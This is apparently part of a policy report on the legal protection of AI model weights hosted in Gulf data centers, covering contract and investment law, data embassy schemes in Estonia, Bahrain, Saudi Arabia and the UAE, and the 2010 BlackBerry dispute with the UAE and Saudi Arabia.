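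The change may matter less than it seems in a dispute about a prosecutor's order, because the duty to give evidence in a criminal case protects society, and Emirati courts would probably have treated it as a matter of public order under the old definition too. The greater danger is that a developer with a good claim loses its award over something unrelated, such as whether the person who signed the arbitration clause had authority.

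The review of the kingdom's cloud rules found that Saudi courts might not apply the parties' chosen law at all. UNCITRAL notes that the court hearing the case decides whether to respect the parties' choice, and advises them to consider where they could enforce a judgment. An American cloud company has most of its assets outside the Gulf, so a developer could win in New York or London and collect there. A local site owner may have no assets outside the host state, in which case the developer would have to ask the courts it had been trying to avoid to enforce a foreign judgment.

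Free-zone courts offer partial protection. ADGM applies English common law directly, while DIFC has its own contract statute. Judges in either zone could award damages against an operator that handed over a model without authority, but they are unlikely to order an operator to defy a federal prosecutor.

DIFC's contract statute excuses a company that could not perform because of something outside its control, but only if the company could not reasonably have taken the problem into account when it signed. An operator that opens a data center in the UAE knows that prosecutors there can demand evidence, so a developer could argue that the operator accepted this risk and should pay for it.

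#### The rule in *Ralli Bros*

English law is a common choice for international contracts, and English courts generally won't enforce a promise that has become illegal in the country where it must be carried out. The rule comes from *Ralli Bros v Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920). English merchants had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, and had agreed to pay part of the freight on arrival. Before the ship arrived, Spain capped the price for carrying jute at 875 pesetas a ton, well below the agreed rate. The shipowners sued for the difference. The Court of Appeal ruled against them because paying it in Barcelona would have broken Spanish law.

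If an operator promises to keep model weights secret at a site in Abu Dhabi, it has to perform that promise there. If Emirati law required it to disclose the weights, an English court would probably not award damages against it for complying.

The rule depends on where the parties have to perform, and a well-drafted contract can use this. In a 1939 case, a Hungarian company argued that Hungary's currency controls prevented it from repaying English bankers. It lost because it owed the money in London, where payment was legal. A developer could similarly require the operator's staff in Seattle to suspend the service, or require the operator to pay a fixed sum in New York if anyone obtains the weights, even under a valid order. Emirati or Saudi law would not make either promise illegal in the United States. An operator would charge a lot for the second promise, if it agreed at all, because it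 would be insuring the developer against a government it doesn't control.

### Promises made by the state itself

Oil companies had a similar problem long before AI developers did. They spent large sums on wells and pipelines they could not move, and the host government could then change the terms. Many asked for a stabilization clause, in which the state promises either that new laws will not apply to the project or that it will compensate the investor for their cost.

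A clause of this kind would protect a developer from a future rule that it must store its decryption keys in the country. It would not limit the powers described earlier, because those are already law, and a clause that froze the law as it stood would preserve them. The developer would need the state to promise not to use its existing powers at the site, and an investment ministry probably could not promise that on behalf of prosecutors and the security services. A special law or a treaty could bind them, which is the idea behind a data embassy.

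The Gulf's oil disputes suggest that such promises have some force. In 1954 Saudi Arabia gave Aristotle Onassis's shipping company priority in carrying Saudi oil. Aramco, then American-owned, objected that its concession let it choose its own tankers. An arbitration tribunal agreed with Aramco in 1958, and the Onassis arrangement failed. Saudi Arabia reacted in 1963 by largely forbidding its agencies to agree to arbitration. Under its 2012 arbitration law, agencies still needed the prime minister's approval to do so unless another law allowed it. A developer with an arbitration clause signed by a Saudi ministry should therefore ask to see that approval.

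Kuwait ended the concession of another American company, Aminoil, in 1977 despite a stabilization clause. The tribunal decided in 1982 that the clause did not clearly rule out nationalization. It awarded Aminoil about $180 million for its oil business, which the company did not get back.

#### Investment treaties

In an investment treaty, each of two states promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to pay them if it takes their property. Most such treaties let an investor take the host state to arbitration without first going through its courts. The United States appears to have no investment treaty in force with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Its framework agreements with both countries provide for talks on trade and investment but don't give companies a right to sue.

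An American developer could own its Gulf business through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host state. Britain has had one with the UAE since the 1990s, and Germany and France have treaties with Saudi Arabia. The choice of owner can determine whether a treaty applies. Hussein Soufraki, a businessman who had agreed to develop a port in Dubai, brought a claim against the UAE under its treaty with Italy, but the tribunal found in 2004 that he had lost his Italian citizenship. It said this problem would not have arisen if he had signed through an Italian company.

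The developer has to set up this structure before a dispute is foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia had announced plain cigarette packaging, then sued under the Hong Kong treaty. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights because the company could already foresee the dispute when it reorganized. Some treaties also require the subsidiary to do real business in its home country, so a company that exists only on paper in London or Frankfurt may not be enough.

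Even then, the developer would have to show that it had made an investment. Treaties often list intellectual property among the assets they protect, but tribunals usually look for a lasting commitment of money in the host country. A developer that owns part of a campus could show this more easily than one that rents machines by the month.

The company would also have to show that copying a file amounts to taking property, even though the original is still in California. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to regulators, the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property and that the government can take it by disclosing it, because its value comes from the right to keep others out. An investment tribunal wouldn't have to follow that reasoning, but it might find it persuasive if the host state had published the model weights or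 given them to a competitor. The claim would be much weaker if a prosecutor had kept a copy locked away as evidence, since tribunals usually accept that states may enforce their criminal law without paying compensation.

A government could also argue national security. In 2011 India canceled a contract leasing satellite capacity to Devas, partly because it wanted the radio spectrum for its military. Some of Devas's American investors had invested through Mauritius and sued under its treaty with India. In 2016 the tribunal held that India's security interests justified taking 60% of the spectrum without compensation, but not the other 40%. A second tribunal rejected the security argument in a claim Deutsche Telekom brought under India's treaty with Germany. The investors then spent years trying to collect. A developer whose model a Gulf army had taken in wartime could expect a similar argument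 and a similarly uncertain result.

#### Arbitration and immunity

A developer can take a state to arbitration without a treaty if the state agrees to it in a contract. The United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all belong to ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, but membership alone does not commit a state to arbitrate a particular claim. When Saudi Arabia joined, it announced that it reserved the right not to submit questions about oil or "acts of sovereignty." Tribunals have treated such announcements as information about a state's intentions, which cannot cancel consent the state gives elsewhere. Since seizing a model would be an obvious act of sovereignty, the developer should still have the kingdom agree in writing that the arbitration clause covers such a seizure.

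Tribunals can order temporary measures to protect a party before they decide a case. In 2010 an ICSID tribunal told Bolivia to suspend criminal proceedings against people connected with a mining company's claim. But appointing a tribunal usually takes months, and an administrator can copy a model in an afternoon. Some arbitration rules provide an emergency arbitrator within days, which might help if the developer learned of a demand in time and the state had agreed to those rules.

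Collecting an award is also harder than winning one. Courts in the United States and Britain generally let a creditor seize a foreign state's property only if the state uses it for business or has agreed to the seizure. Embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves have extra protection. Emirati and Saudi law have also long shielded public property from creditors.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have large commercial investments abroad, mostly through state-owned funds and companies. American courts presume that these entities are separate from the state and not liable for its debts. Before a developer with an award against Saudi Arabia could seize the Public Investment Fund's shares in American companies, it would have to prove that the government controlled the fund so closely that the two were effectively one, or that treating them as separate would be unjust. The developer could avoid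 this argument by having the fund guarantee the state's promise when the parties sign the contract.

If the developer has no arbitration agreement, it can try to sue in an American court. Foreign states normally have immunity there too, except in some cases about property taken in violation of international law. That exception requires a commercial link between the United States and either the property or the state body that has it, and it would be hard to apply to a copied file whose location nobody can establish. The developer could also ask the US government to take up its claim, but the government would then decide whether to pursue it and when to settle.

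### Assurances between governments

The agreement behind Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 gives Microsoft a remedy against G42 but may not protect it from the UAE government's demands. The companies described their Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as binding. Microsoft told Reuters that year that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts and could pursue G42's assets in other countries. The full text is not public, and nothing the parties have disclosed gives Microsoft a claim against the UAE or limits what Emirati prosecutors and security agencies may demand. Other developers, such as OpenAI, could not enforce the agreement unless it gave them that right. If the UAE disregarded the assurances, the US government's response would be political, and it might prefer to overlook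 one company's loss to protect the wider relationship.

### Whether the prospect of paying is enough

Poland took a factory at Chorzów from its German owners. In its 1928 *Chorzów Factory* decision, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that compensation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of an illegal act. Poland could have returned the factory or paid what it was worth. If a state seized a drive holding a model's weights, returning the drive and paying the cost of training would not wipe out the consequences, because another copy may exist. If the weights would help someone build weapons or break into computer networks, some of the harm would fall on people who were not party to the contract.

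This is a strong argument against relying on damages to remedy a taking. People who trust the Gulf states' incentives can reply that damages don't have to remedy anything if the threat of them prevents the taking. Companies already keep gold, aircraft and confidential records in countries that could seize them, and the host government usually leaves them alone because it wants companies to keep bringing more.

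Deterrence is weakest when the host state needs the model most and is unlikely to be caught taking it. Suppose a copy of the model is worth $1 billion to the state, and getting caught would cost it $20 billion in damages, lost chips and departing customers. The state would lose on average by taking the copy if the chance of getting caught were above 5%. If a war raised the copy's value to $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. These figures are invented, and governments don't make decisions this neatly.

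Legal damages are probably a small part of the $20 billion. Even an award the size of Aminoil's would be tiny compared with what the UAE plans to invest in the United States. The larger threat is the loss of chips and customers. Arbitration could still strengthen that threat by establishing what happened. ICSID publishes a list of its cases, so other tenants would at least learn that a developer had filed a claim against the state. Commercial arbitration is usually private, and a state could settle a claim before outsiders heard of it.

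To work as a deterrent, the penalty also has to fall on whoever decides to take the model. A security agency that wants a model may not care what the finance ministry later pays for it, and damages against an independent American operator would punish a company that had no real choice. G42, however, is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. If his agencies took Microsoft's model through G42, any penalty imposed in London would fall on his own company. Microsoft's remedy is therefore a better deterrent than one would expect from an agreement between companies.

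Contracts and investment protections depend on someone discovering that the model's weights were copied. A developer could make discovery more likely by giving each site a slightly different version of the weights, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. This works only if the developer can examine the copy. A ministry that ran the model on its own machines and never published it could keep the copying secret for years, and by then the developer would probably have released a better model.

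That delay strengthens the defenders' case when the model is an ordinary commercial one, because a government would be risking its chip supply for something it could soon rent or download. It helps much less with a model its developer has withheld as too dangerous. The host state could not legally buy that model, and a year's use of it might be worth more than the business the state would lose.

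## Whether data embassies remove the host state's power

In a data embassy arrangement, the host state itself agrees to limit its power over a data center, which addresses the main weakness of a hosting contract. Estonia got such a promise from Luxembourg in 2017, but only for data that the Estonian state stores there. No similar agreement appears to be in force for a private developer's model in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A Saudi draft law could cover such a model, though the kingdom would keep broad powers to intervene.

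### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

Estonia runs much of its government online, and in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. It later decided to keep copies of its most important data in another country so the state could keep working if it lost its systems at home. In June 2017 Luxembourg agreed to provide a room in a government data center. *Projet de loi* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the bill to approve the agreement in Luxembourg's parliament, contains the agreement's full text and the government's explanation.

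Under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, no official, judge, soldier or police officer from Luxembourg may enter the data embassy's room without the approval of Estonia's representative, and the room is exempt from search and requisition (Article 3). The equipment belongs to Estonia and has "immunity from every form of legal process" (Article 5). Everything Estonia stores there counts as part of its archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize (Article 6). Luxembourg must also give the room the same protection as its own facilities, which its government took to mean NATO's standards for physical security.

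The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 already gave embassies this kind of protection, but Estonia and Luxembourg wrote in their agreement that the convention "is not sufficient" for hosting data. It protects the premises and archives of a diplomatic mission, and a server room full of tax records is not clearly either one. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the data center was not legally an embassy and that the convention did not apply to it, although the agreement's immunities closely followed the convention's. Lawyers sometimes blur this distinction, as when Al Tamimi & Company's *Diplomatic immunity for data* describes Estonia's servers as "sovereign embassies." A state that wants this protection has to negotiate each immunity, because calling a data center an embassy does not give it any.

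A lease or cloud contract could not have bound Luxembourg's police. Patrick Houtsch, director of the Luxembourg government's information technology center, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud, but "would not have the same guarantees." Monaco followed Estonia and opened a site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

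The agreement has gaps that would matter more in a less friendly country. Luxembourg may presume Estonia's approval to enter in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective action. This lets people into the room with the servers but doesn't permit them to search the data. The agreement also gives individuals no immunity, so prosecutors could question a local technician.

Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their data embassy agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand over the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative. If it can't identify one, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, it must protect the data as it would its own archives. Disputes that the two governments can't settle go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Only the two states can bring a case, so a company with data stored there would have to ask Estonia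 to act for it.

### Bahrain's law for foreign cloud customers

Bahrain extended the data embassy idea to private companies in 2018, using a domestic law instead of a treaty. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* subjects a foreign customer's content to the laws of the customer's home country and gives that country's courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over it (Section 3).

The law's definition of customer content should cover model weights, whether a developer uploads the model to Bahrain or trains it there. The definition includes software and data that a customer transfers to the cloud provider, as well as "computational results" that the customer derives from the service.

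The home country can order the cloud provider directly to disclose, preserve or protect the content. The provider must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order. If the home country's authorities ask, a Bahraini judge or the attorney general must enforce an order that is final and no longer open to appeal. A developer could protect its model by getting a court in the home country to order the operator not to tamper with the weights. Bahraini officials would then have to help enforce that order if asked, but only after any appeals, which might take years.

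Bahrain's cabinet has to designate both the home country and the data center before the law applies. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a white paper written with the consultancy Bain & Company, gives Switzerland as an example of a country whose law can govern data in Bahrain. An American developer would need to confirm that the United States has also been designated. The operator must also offer cloud services "to the public," which might exclude a data center built for a single developer.

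Bahrain's law gives up jurisdiction over the content but grants no immunity to the building, the machines or the staff. Police investigating the operator for fraud could presumably still enter and remove drives, though they would have no jurisdiction over the developer's files on them. The cabinet can also take a country or data center off the list, and the protection then ends after 120 days.

A later decree could repeal the law. This is the main disadvantage of a statute compared with a treaty, because under international law a state cannot use its own statutes to excuse breaking a treaty.

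Bahrain also cannot waive another country's jurisdiction. If a Swiss bank stored its files with an American cloud company in Bahrain, the Bahraini authorities would treat Swiss law as the only law that applied, but an American judge could still order the company to produce the files under the CLOUD Act.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced in Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The kingdom's communications regulator, CST (2025), published a draft law on 14 April and took comments for a month. Computer Weekly reported that some analysts and industry insiders thought the law would help the kingdom obtain AI chips that American export controls then restricted.

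The draft would create three kinds of "hub," each a data center or a physically isolated, clearly marked part of one. They differ in who runs them and in how much of its authority the kingdom would give up.

#### Private hubs (Articles 3 and 4)

A private hub closely resembles Estonia's arrangement. A foreign government, which the draft calls the guest country, would run the hub for its own use under a bilateral agreement with the kingdom. The guest country's law would apply inside the hub.

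According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the draft offers immunities for "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack" but leaves their extent to the bilateral agreement. Immunity for staff would improve on Estonia's agreement, since an official who can't enter a data center can still threaten the people who work there. The kingdom would protect the hub and supply the resources it needs. In return, the guest country could not use the hub in ways that compromised Saudi infrastructure or digital goals (Yates, 2025, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*).

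Saudi authorities could enter a private hub in an emergency. In *KSA* (2025), O'Connell gives fires and national emergencies as examples. If national emergencies include those the king declares, the state could decide on its own to enter the hub. A guest country would want its agreement to limit entry to immediate physical dangers and to require one of its own staff to be present.

#### Extended hubs (Articles 5 and 6)

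A company would run an extended hub under the guest country's law. It could host data for itself or for its subscribers, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). O'Connell describes these hubs more narrowly, as hosting data for the guest country. In its notice, the regulator aims both extended and virtual hubs at "major AI and Cloud Computing companies" with customers around the world, which supports the wider reading.

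The guest country and the operator would each need an agreement with the Saudi side. The guest country would also have to guarantee that the operator followed the law and international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity. Yates reports that the rules for private hubs would apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise, so the immunities would presumably apply too. But CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) calls the wording on this "not crystal clear," so a company should want the bilateral agreement to list each immunity. Outside the hub, the operator would remain subject to Saudi law unless specifically exempted.

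#### Virtual hubs (Articles 7 and 8)

Virtual hubs are closer to Bahrain's system. A Saudi-incorporated cloud provider with government approval would host content for foreign customers, and the law of each customer's home country would govern that customer's content. Saudi Arabia would have to approve the home country but would not necessarily need an agreement with it. The home country's courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce their final orders.

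CMS lists no immunities for virtual hubs, so Saudi officers could probably still enter the building and question the staff, even though another country's law would govern the files.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | The guest country's | The operator's or its subscribers' | The provider's foreign customers' |
| Who runs it | The guest country | An approved operator | An approved Saudi-incorporated provider |
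| Agreement between states | Required | Required | Not necessarily |
| Law that applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | The customer's home country's, if approved |
| Immunities | Wide, as the two states agree | Possibly the same | None listed |
| Protection after termination | As the two states agree | As the two states agree | 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |

#### The powers the kingdom would keep

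Saudi authorities could act against a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or if they thought it might amount to interference in another country's internal affairs. Pinsent Masons reports that they would act under Saudi or international law, so the ordinary powers to search premises and demand evidence seem to apply again.

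"Could constitute" is a low standard for an AI model with millions of users. Someone might ask the model for help breaking into a ministry's network, or a foreign intelligence service might use it to study a neighboring country's leaders. In either case, officials could argue that hosting the model was potentially harmful. The developer could reply that one user's conduct does not justify copying the weights, but the published legal guides mention no requirement that a judge hear that argument before the weights are copied.

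Article 9 would let the Council of Ministers or its delegate end any hub agreement or approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with a guest country ended. The crown prince oversees the domestic security service and, as prime minister, also heads the council that could end a hub's protection.

A 120-day transition should be long enough for a developer that hosts only a model, because it has the original at home and can delete the Saudi copy in minutes. A company with years of customer records might need all 120 days. The model would be at risk during the transition because it would still be on Saudi territory after the government had decided that the arrangement threatened its security. The developer would be wise to withdraw its decryption key and erase the weights as soon as it received the notice.

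The draft also contains a general rule that nothing in it prejudices the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Read broadly, this rule could override the protections of every kind of hub. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia has no such rule. Private and extended hubs would be safer than virtual ones because the kingdom would also have made a commitment to another state, and Article 81 of the Basic Law preserves such commitments. For example, if a bilateral agreement required two years' notice, the kingdom would break international law by ending it with less.

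#### Its status in December 2026

The draft does not appear to have become law. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026, as did Nighat on 27 August, and no announcement of its adoption seems to have followed. The Saudi government is still interested in AI. The cabinet designated 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence," and regulators have since issued other AI policies and consultations, which DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) summarizes.

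The draft law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith. Even if the government published it this week, it would not apply until February 2027. A developer that puts a model in AWS's new Saudi region when it opens this month will therefore have to rely on its contract and its encryption. The final text could also differ from the 2025 draft, particularly in the immunities it offers companies.

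### The UAE's Digital Embassies

In the UAE, data embassies are so far an announced policy and a commercial service. G42 launched Digital Embassies and Greenshield in January 2026. Digital Embassies are agreements between governments that settle in advance whose law governs the data. Greenshield is the technical controls that G42's infrastructure company, Core42, would use to carry out those agreements. These controls include rules on who can log in and how auditors check the system. G42 compares sovereignty under this scheme to a "flag that travels with a workload." Core42 has sites in North America and Europe as well as the UAE.

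Only the state could grant an exemption from Emirati law. G42 cannot stop a prosecutor from searching a data center, and its announcement cites no statute that would prevent such a search. In August, Nighat described Bahrain as the only country to have passed a data embassy law, which suggests that the UAE had not passed one by then.

The UAE exempts its financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law, but not from criminal law. A data embassy would instead need an exemption from criminal law, because a tenant can already choose a foreign law for most commercial disputes and mainly needs protection from prosecutors and security agencies.

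When the Emirati president visited New Delhi in January 2026, he and India's prime minister told officials to look into setting up data embassies between their countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement* (2026). The *List of Outcomes* from India's Prime Minister's Office also records an agreement to explore the idea. Neither document specifies which country would host the other's data, what kinds of data would qualify, or whether the host's police would lose access.

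India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described the plan to reporters as a secure repository for data a country considers strategically important, according to Times of Oman's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* (2026). His description suggests the plan is meant for government records more than commercial AI models. In August, Nighat still described India as exploring the arrangement.

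Under Greenshield, G42 would also be responsible for enforcing a digital embassy's rules against the UAE's national security adviser, who controls the company. An agreement between the United States and the UAE could avoid this by requiring that an American company run the controls and that the decryption keys stay in the United States.

### Whether a developer's weights would qualify

Most data embassies are for governments, but the Bahraini law and two of the Saudi hubs could also cover a private company's model.

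| Scheme | In force? | Could it cover a private developer's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement like Estonia's | Yes, between Estonia and Luxembourg | Only if the developer's government stored them as its own |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | Yes | Yes, if the cabinet has designated the developer's country and the data center |
| Saudi private hub | No | No, except for a model hosted for the guest country's own use |
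| Saudi extended hub | No | Yes, with a bilateral agreement |
| Saudi virtual hub | No | Yes, if the kingdom approves the developer's country |
| UAE Digital Embassies | No statute apparent | Only if an agreement between governments included private companies |

The US government could in theory copy Estonia by leasing a room in the Gulf and storing the developer's weights there on machines it owns. This might suit a model that American embassies and military bases in the region use. It would be an unusual way to run a commercial chatbot, and the developer would have to give its own government custody of the weights.

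If the site in the hypothetical case were in Saudi Arabia, an extended hub would be the developer's best option. A virtual hub would be easier to set up, because the American cloud company's Saudi subsidiary could apply to run it and the US government might not have to sign anything. But under a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could act whenever they reasonably thought the model might be harmful, and the building and staff would have no clear immunity.

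An extended hub would first require an agreement between the US and Saudi governments that expressly protected private companies' files. The cloud company would need its own agreement with the responsible Saudi authority, and would have to move the developer's machines and backups into an isolated part of the site. The agreement between the governments should also cover the technicians, since they work for a Saudi company and might not count as the hub's staff.

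Suppose a Saudi investigator ordered the operator to hand over the weights. The operator could reply that American law governs the hub, and the guards could turn officers away at the door. The investigator could still summon the developer's sales director from an office elsewhere in Riyadh, or question a technician at home, unless the agreement also protected staff outside the hub. The building's owner would still supply the power and cooling, and could be ordered to cut them. That would threaten the developer's revenue more than the secrecy of its weights, because it would stop the service but also clear the readable weights from the machines' memory.

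An extended hub would also solve some problems for the US government. US regulators cannot inspect a data center in Riyadh without Saudi consent, but a bilateral agreement could give them the right to do so. American and Saudi law would be less likely to conflict, because an American judge's warrant would be valid inside the hub. The Commerce Department still appears to control licences for advanced chip exports to Saudi Arabia, so it could ask for such an agreement in return for approving them.

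But the US government would have to guarantee a private company's conduct, and any dispute over the hub would become a dispute with the Saudi government. A developer would welcome US support, though American diplomats might prefer to stay out of an argument about one company's files, particularly if they needed Saudi help with something else.

### Sovereignty washing or a useful safeguard

Nighat asks whether data embassies are a form of "sovereignty washing," which gives a country the appearance of control without the substance. Estonia spent decades building digital government before it moved any data abroad, and most countries now considering data embassies lack that experience. No standard legal model exists, so each pair of governments has to negotiate jurisdiction, oversight and access at a time when Nighat thinks trust between states is scarce. Nighat worries most that data embassies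 will work well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud.

The World Economic Forum and Bain are more optimistic. Many countries lack the land, electricity or money to build large AI data centers quickly, and a data embassy would let them use another country's capacity under their own law. The white paper calls this a "credible option" when governments manage it well. It also proposes a voluntary common framework for negotiations, which would address Nighat's complaint that there is no standard model.

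Several of the framework's safeguards would suit a developer. Tenants could use end-to-end encryption without giving any intermediary the keys. The operator would log every host-state request for access, and an independent body, such as a joint commission of the two countries, would regularly review the records and audit results. The paper warns that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections," meaning that legal immunity is of little use if nobody can see whether the host respects it.

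The white paper offers less support for hosting a frontier model. It describes newer arrangements, such as the Saudi draft and Bahrain's law, as extending home-country protection to storage and computing for "non-sensitive data," but a developer's most capable model is among the most sensitive files a private company can own. Nighat's objection to American chips and cloud platforms, however, matters little to an American developer, which would rather depend on American suppliers than on Gulf ones. The developer would still depend on the host state to honor the agreement.

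States often respect the similar immunities of ordinary embassies and consulates, even under pressure, but they are physically able to violate them. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018, Turkish police waited 13 days for Saudi consent before searching the building. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept him in custody.

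States have strong reasons not to enter each other's embassies, since their own could be entered in return and a raid is easy to notice. Both reasons are weaker for a data embassy in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be hosting American models without necessarily keeping anything comparable in the United States, and an administrator could copy the weights without a visible raid. An agreement could address the second problem by requiring the machines to send their access logs to the United States continuously and allowing the developer to shut the model down whenever the logs stop.

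## How the powers have been used

In 2010 the UAE and Saudi Arabia each threatened to cut off BlackBerry services because they could not monitor messages that the phone's Canadian maker encrypted and sent through servers abroad. The dispute is the clearest public example of how the two governments treat a foreign company that is slow to give them the access they want. Evidence from later years is weaker because companies' counts of government requests omit informal pressure and anything the companies are not allowed to disclose.

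### The BlackBerry dispute

Research In Motion (RIM), the maker of the BlackBerry, ran its own network, with servers in Canada, Britain and other countries. Its customers' messages therefore left the Gulf encrypted and were harder for local authorities to tap than messages from other phones. In July 2010 the Emirati telecommunications regulator complained that the BlackBerry was the only device in the country that immediately sent its data abroad, according to Gulf News' *A brief timeline of the popular Blackberry service in the UAE*. IEEE Spectrum's *Some Blackberry Services In UAE and Saudi Arabia To Be Cut* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the UAE feared its courts couldn't compel RIM to turn over data. Emirati prosecutors would face much the same problem with an AI developer that keeps its decryption key in California.

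In 2009 the state-owned phone company Etisalat told its BlackBerry customers to install an "upgrade" that it said would improve the service. RIM tested the software, announced that it could let outsiders read private information on the phones, and told users how to remove it (Schreck, 2010, *UAE to ban BlackBerry services, Saudi follows suit*, Associated Press). Public accounts don't establish whether anyone in the government ordered this. A local company that installs software on a data center's machines could use an update in the same way, so the developer would need to be able to inspect it.

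#### What the two governments demanded

On 1 August 2010 the UAE announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October. The regulator's head, Mohamed al-Ghanim, told an Emirati newspaper that BlackBerry's maker, RIM, had refused to provide its services from inside the country, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *UAE to suspend BlackBerry functionality*. A Reuters report in the Mail & Guardian (2010) said the UAE had demanded encrypted servers on its territory so that the government could seek access to emails and other data. Al-Ghanim also complained that RIM appeared to comply with similar rules in other countries.

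Saudi Arabia's demand was narrower than the UAE's, but its deadline was much shorter. Two days after the Emirati announcement, the Saudi regulator ordered the kingdom's three mobile operators to block BlackBerry's Messenger service that Friday or face a fine of $1.3 million, AFP (2010) reported. The kingdom wanted servers in Riyadh and the ability to monitor Messenger for national security, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Saudi Arabia was BlackBerry's largest market in the Gulf, with about 700,000 users.

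Both governments could put pressure on local phone companies, without which a BlackBerry was of little use, so neither had to enforce an order in Canada. A Gulf government could similarly order a carrier to disconnect an AI data center. The developer would then lose its local revenue even if nobody could read its model.

BlackBerry service in Saudi Arabia went down on Friday 6 August 2010 and returned about four hours later, according to users cited in The Independent's *BlackBerry services restored in Saudi despite ban*. The next day an unnamed Saudi official told the Associated Press (2010) that RIM had agreed to put a server in the kingdom and that technicians were testing how to install it. On 10 August the regulator extended the reprieve from the ban indefinitely while it worked with the phone companies to meet its remaining requirements, according to *Saudis extend BlackBerry ban reprieve*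 (2010).

The Emirati ban never took effect. Three days before the deadline, the state news agency WAM (2010) published a statement in which the regulator declared that BlackBerry now complied with its rules and praised RIM's "positive engagement and collaboration." About 500,000 people in the UAE would have lost the services. Schreck (2010) wrote in *UAE, BlackBerry resolve dispute, averting ban* that it wasn't clear what RIM had conceded, if anything.

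#### What RIM gave up

The most detailed account of the Saudi deal comes from one unnamed person close to the talks, whom Reuters quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *RIM to share some BlackBerry codes with Saudis* (2010). According to this person, RIM first agreed to put a server at each of the three phone companies, but this proved impractical. RIM then offered the interior ministry and the intelligence services a PIN and code for every BlackBerry registered in the kingdom, which would let them read Messenger texts to and from Saudi users. The official who spoke to the Associated Press also said Saudi Arabia would get access to Messenger, but described a server and no codes.

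RIM declined to discuss the talks, and its general denials did not rule out a deal. RCR Wireless reported that RIM called unfounded any claim that it had given one government "something unique" that it had not offered to all the others. RIM could truthfully have said this even if it had offered codes to several governments. Under principles that RIM listed for lawful access, published by the Indian newspaper DNA, phone companies' access should stay within each country's law and judicial oversight and should be no greater than their access to competing services.

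A business that ran its own BlackBerry Enterprise Server for corporate email could create its own encryption key, and RIM had no copy. RIM told customers that it would "simply be unable to accommodate any request" for a key, according to The National's *Full RIM customer statement on BlackBerry security issues*. Michael Lazaridis, RIM's co-chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that he would comply with a court's interception order by handing over "the encrypted stream." The published accounts of the dispute contain no example of either government obtaining a corporate customer's key from RIM.

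RIM's experience supports letting the tenant keep the encryption key. RIM had useful access to offer for Messenger but none for corporate email, so it could refuse requests for the email. The comparison doesn't hold once a model is running, because RIM's servers could pass on an email without decrypting it, while a data center has to decrypt a model to run it.

In April 2011 the UAE regulator told the country's two phone companies to offer BlackBerry's corporate service only to organizations with an Emirati trade licence and at least 20 accounts, The National reported. Individuals and smaller businesses could still use the ordinary service, which did not rely on private servers. RIM said officials had told it that any new policy would apply to all providers of corporate email on phones, according to Associated Press' *BlackBerry maker* (2011).

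A regulator could treat AI tenants the same way, letting a company as large as OpenAI keep its keys abroad while requiring smaller developers to use a key service inside the country. The large tenants might then have little reason to object on behalf of the smaller ones.

#### What the dispute can show

Both governments have kept the terms of their settlements private. It is unclear whether RIM ever installed a Saudi server, whether the UAE got the kind of access described for Saudi Arabia, or how often officials used any access they obtained. An AI developer could face the same uncertainty if a regulator announced that its data center operator had become "compliant" and neither the regulator nor the operator would explain what had changed.

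The UAE and Saudi Arabia both threatened a service that hundreds of thousands of people used, and both settled through private negotiation instead of a court case. People who trust the Gulf states can point out that the only reported interruption lasted four hours, and that the UAE backed down from a ban that would have damaged Dubai's reputation as a business center. Critics can reply that the governments stopped because they got what they wanted, and the public evidence fits either reading.

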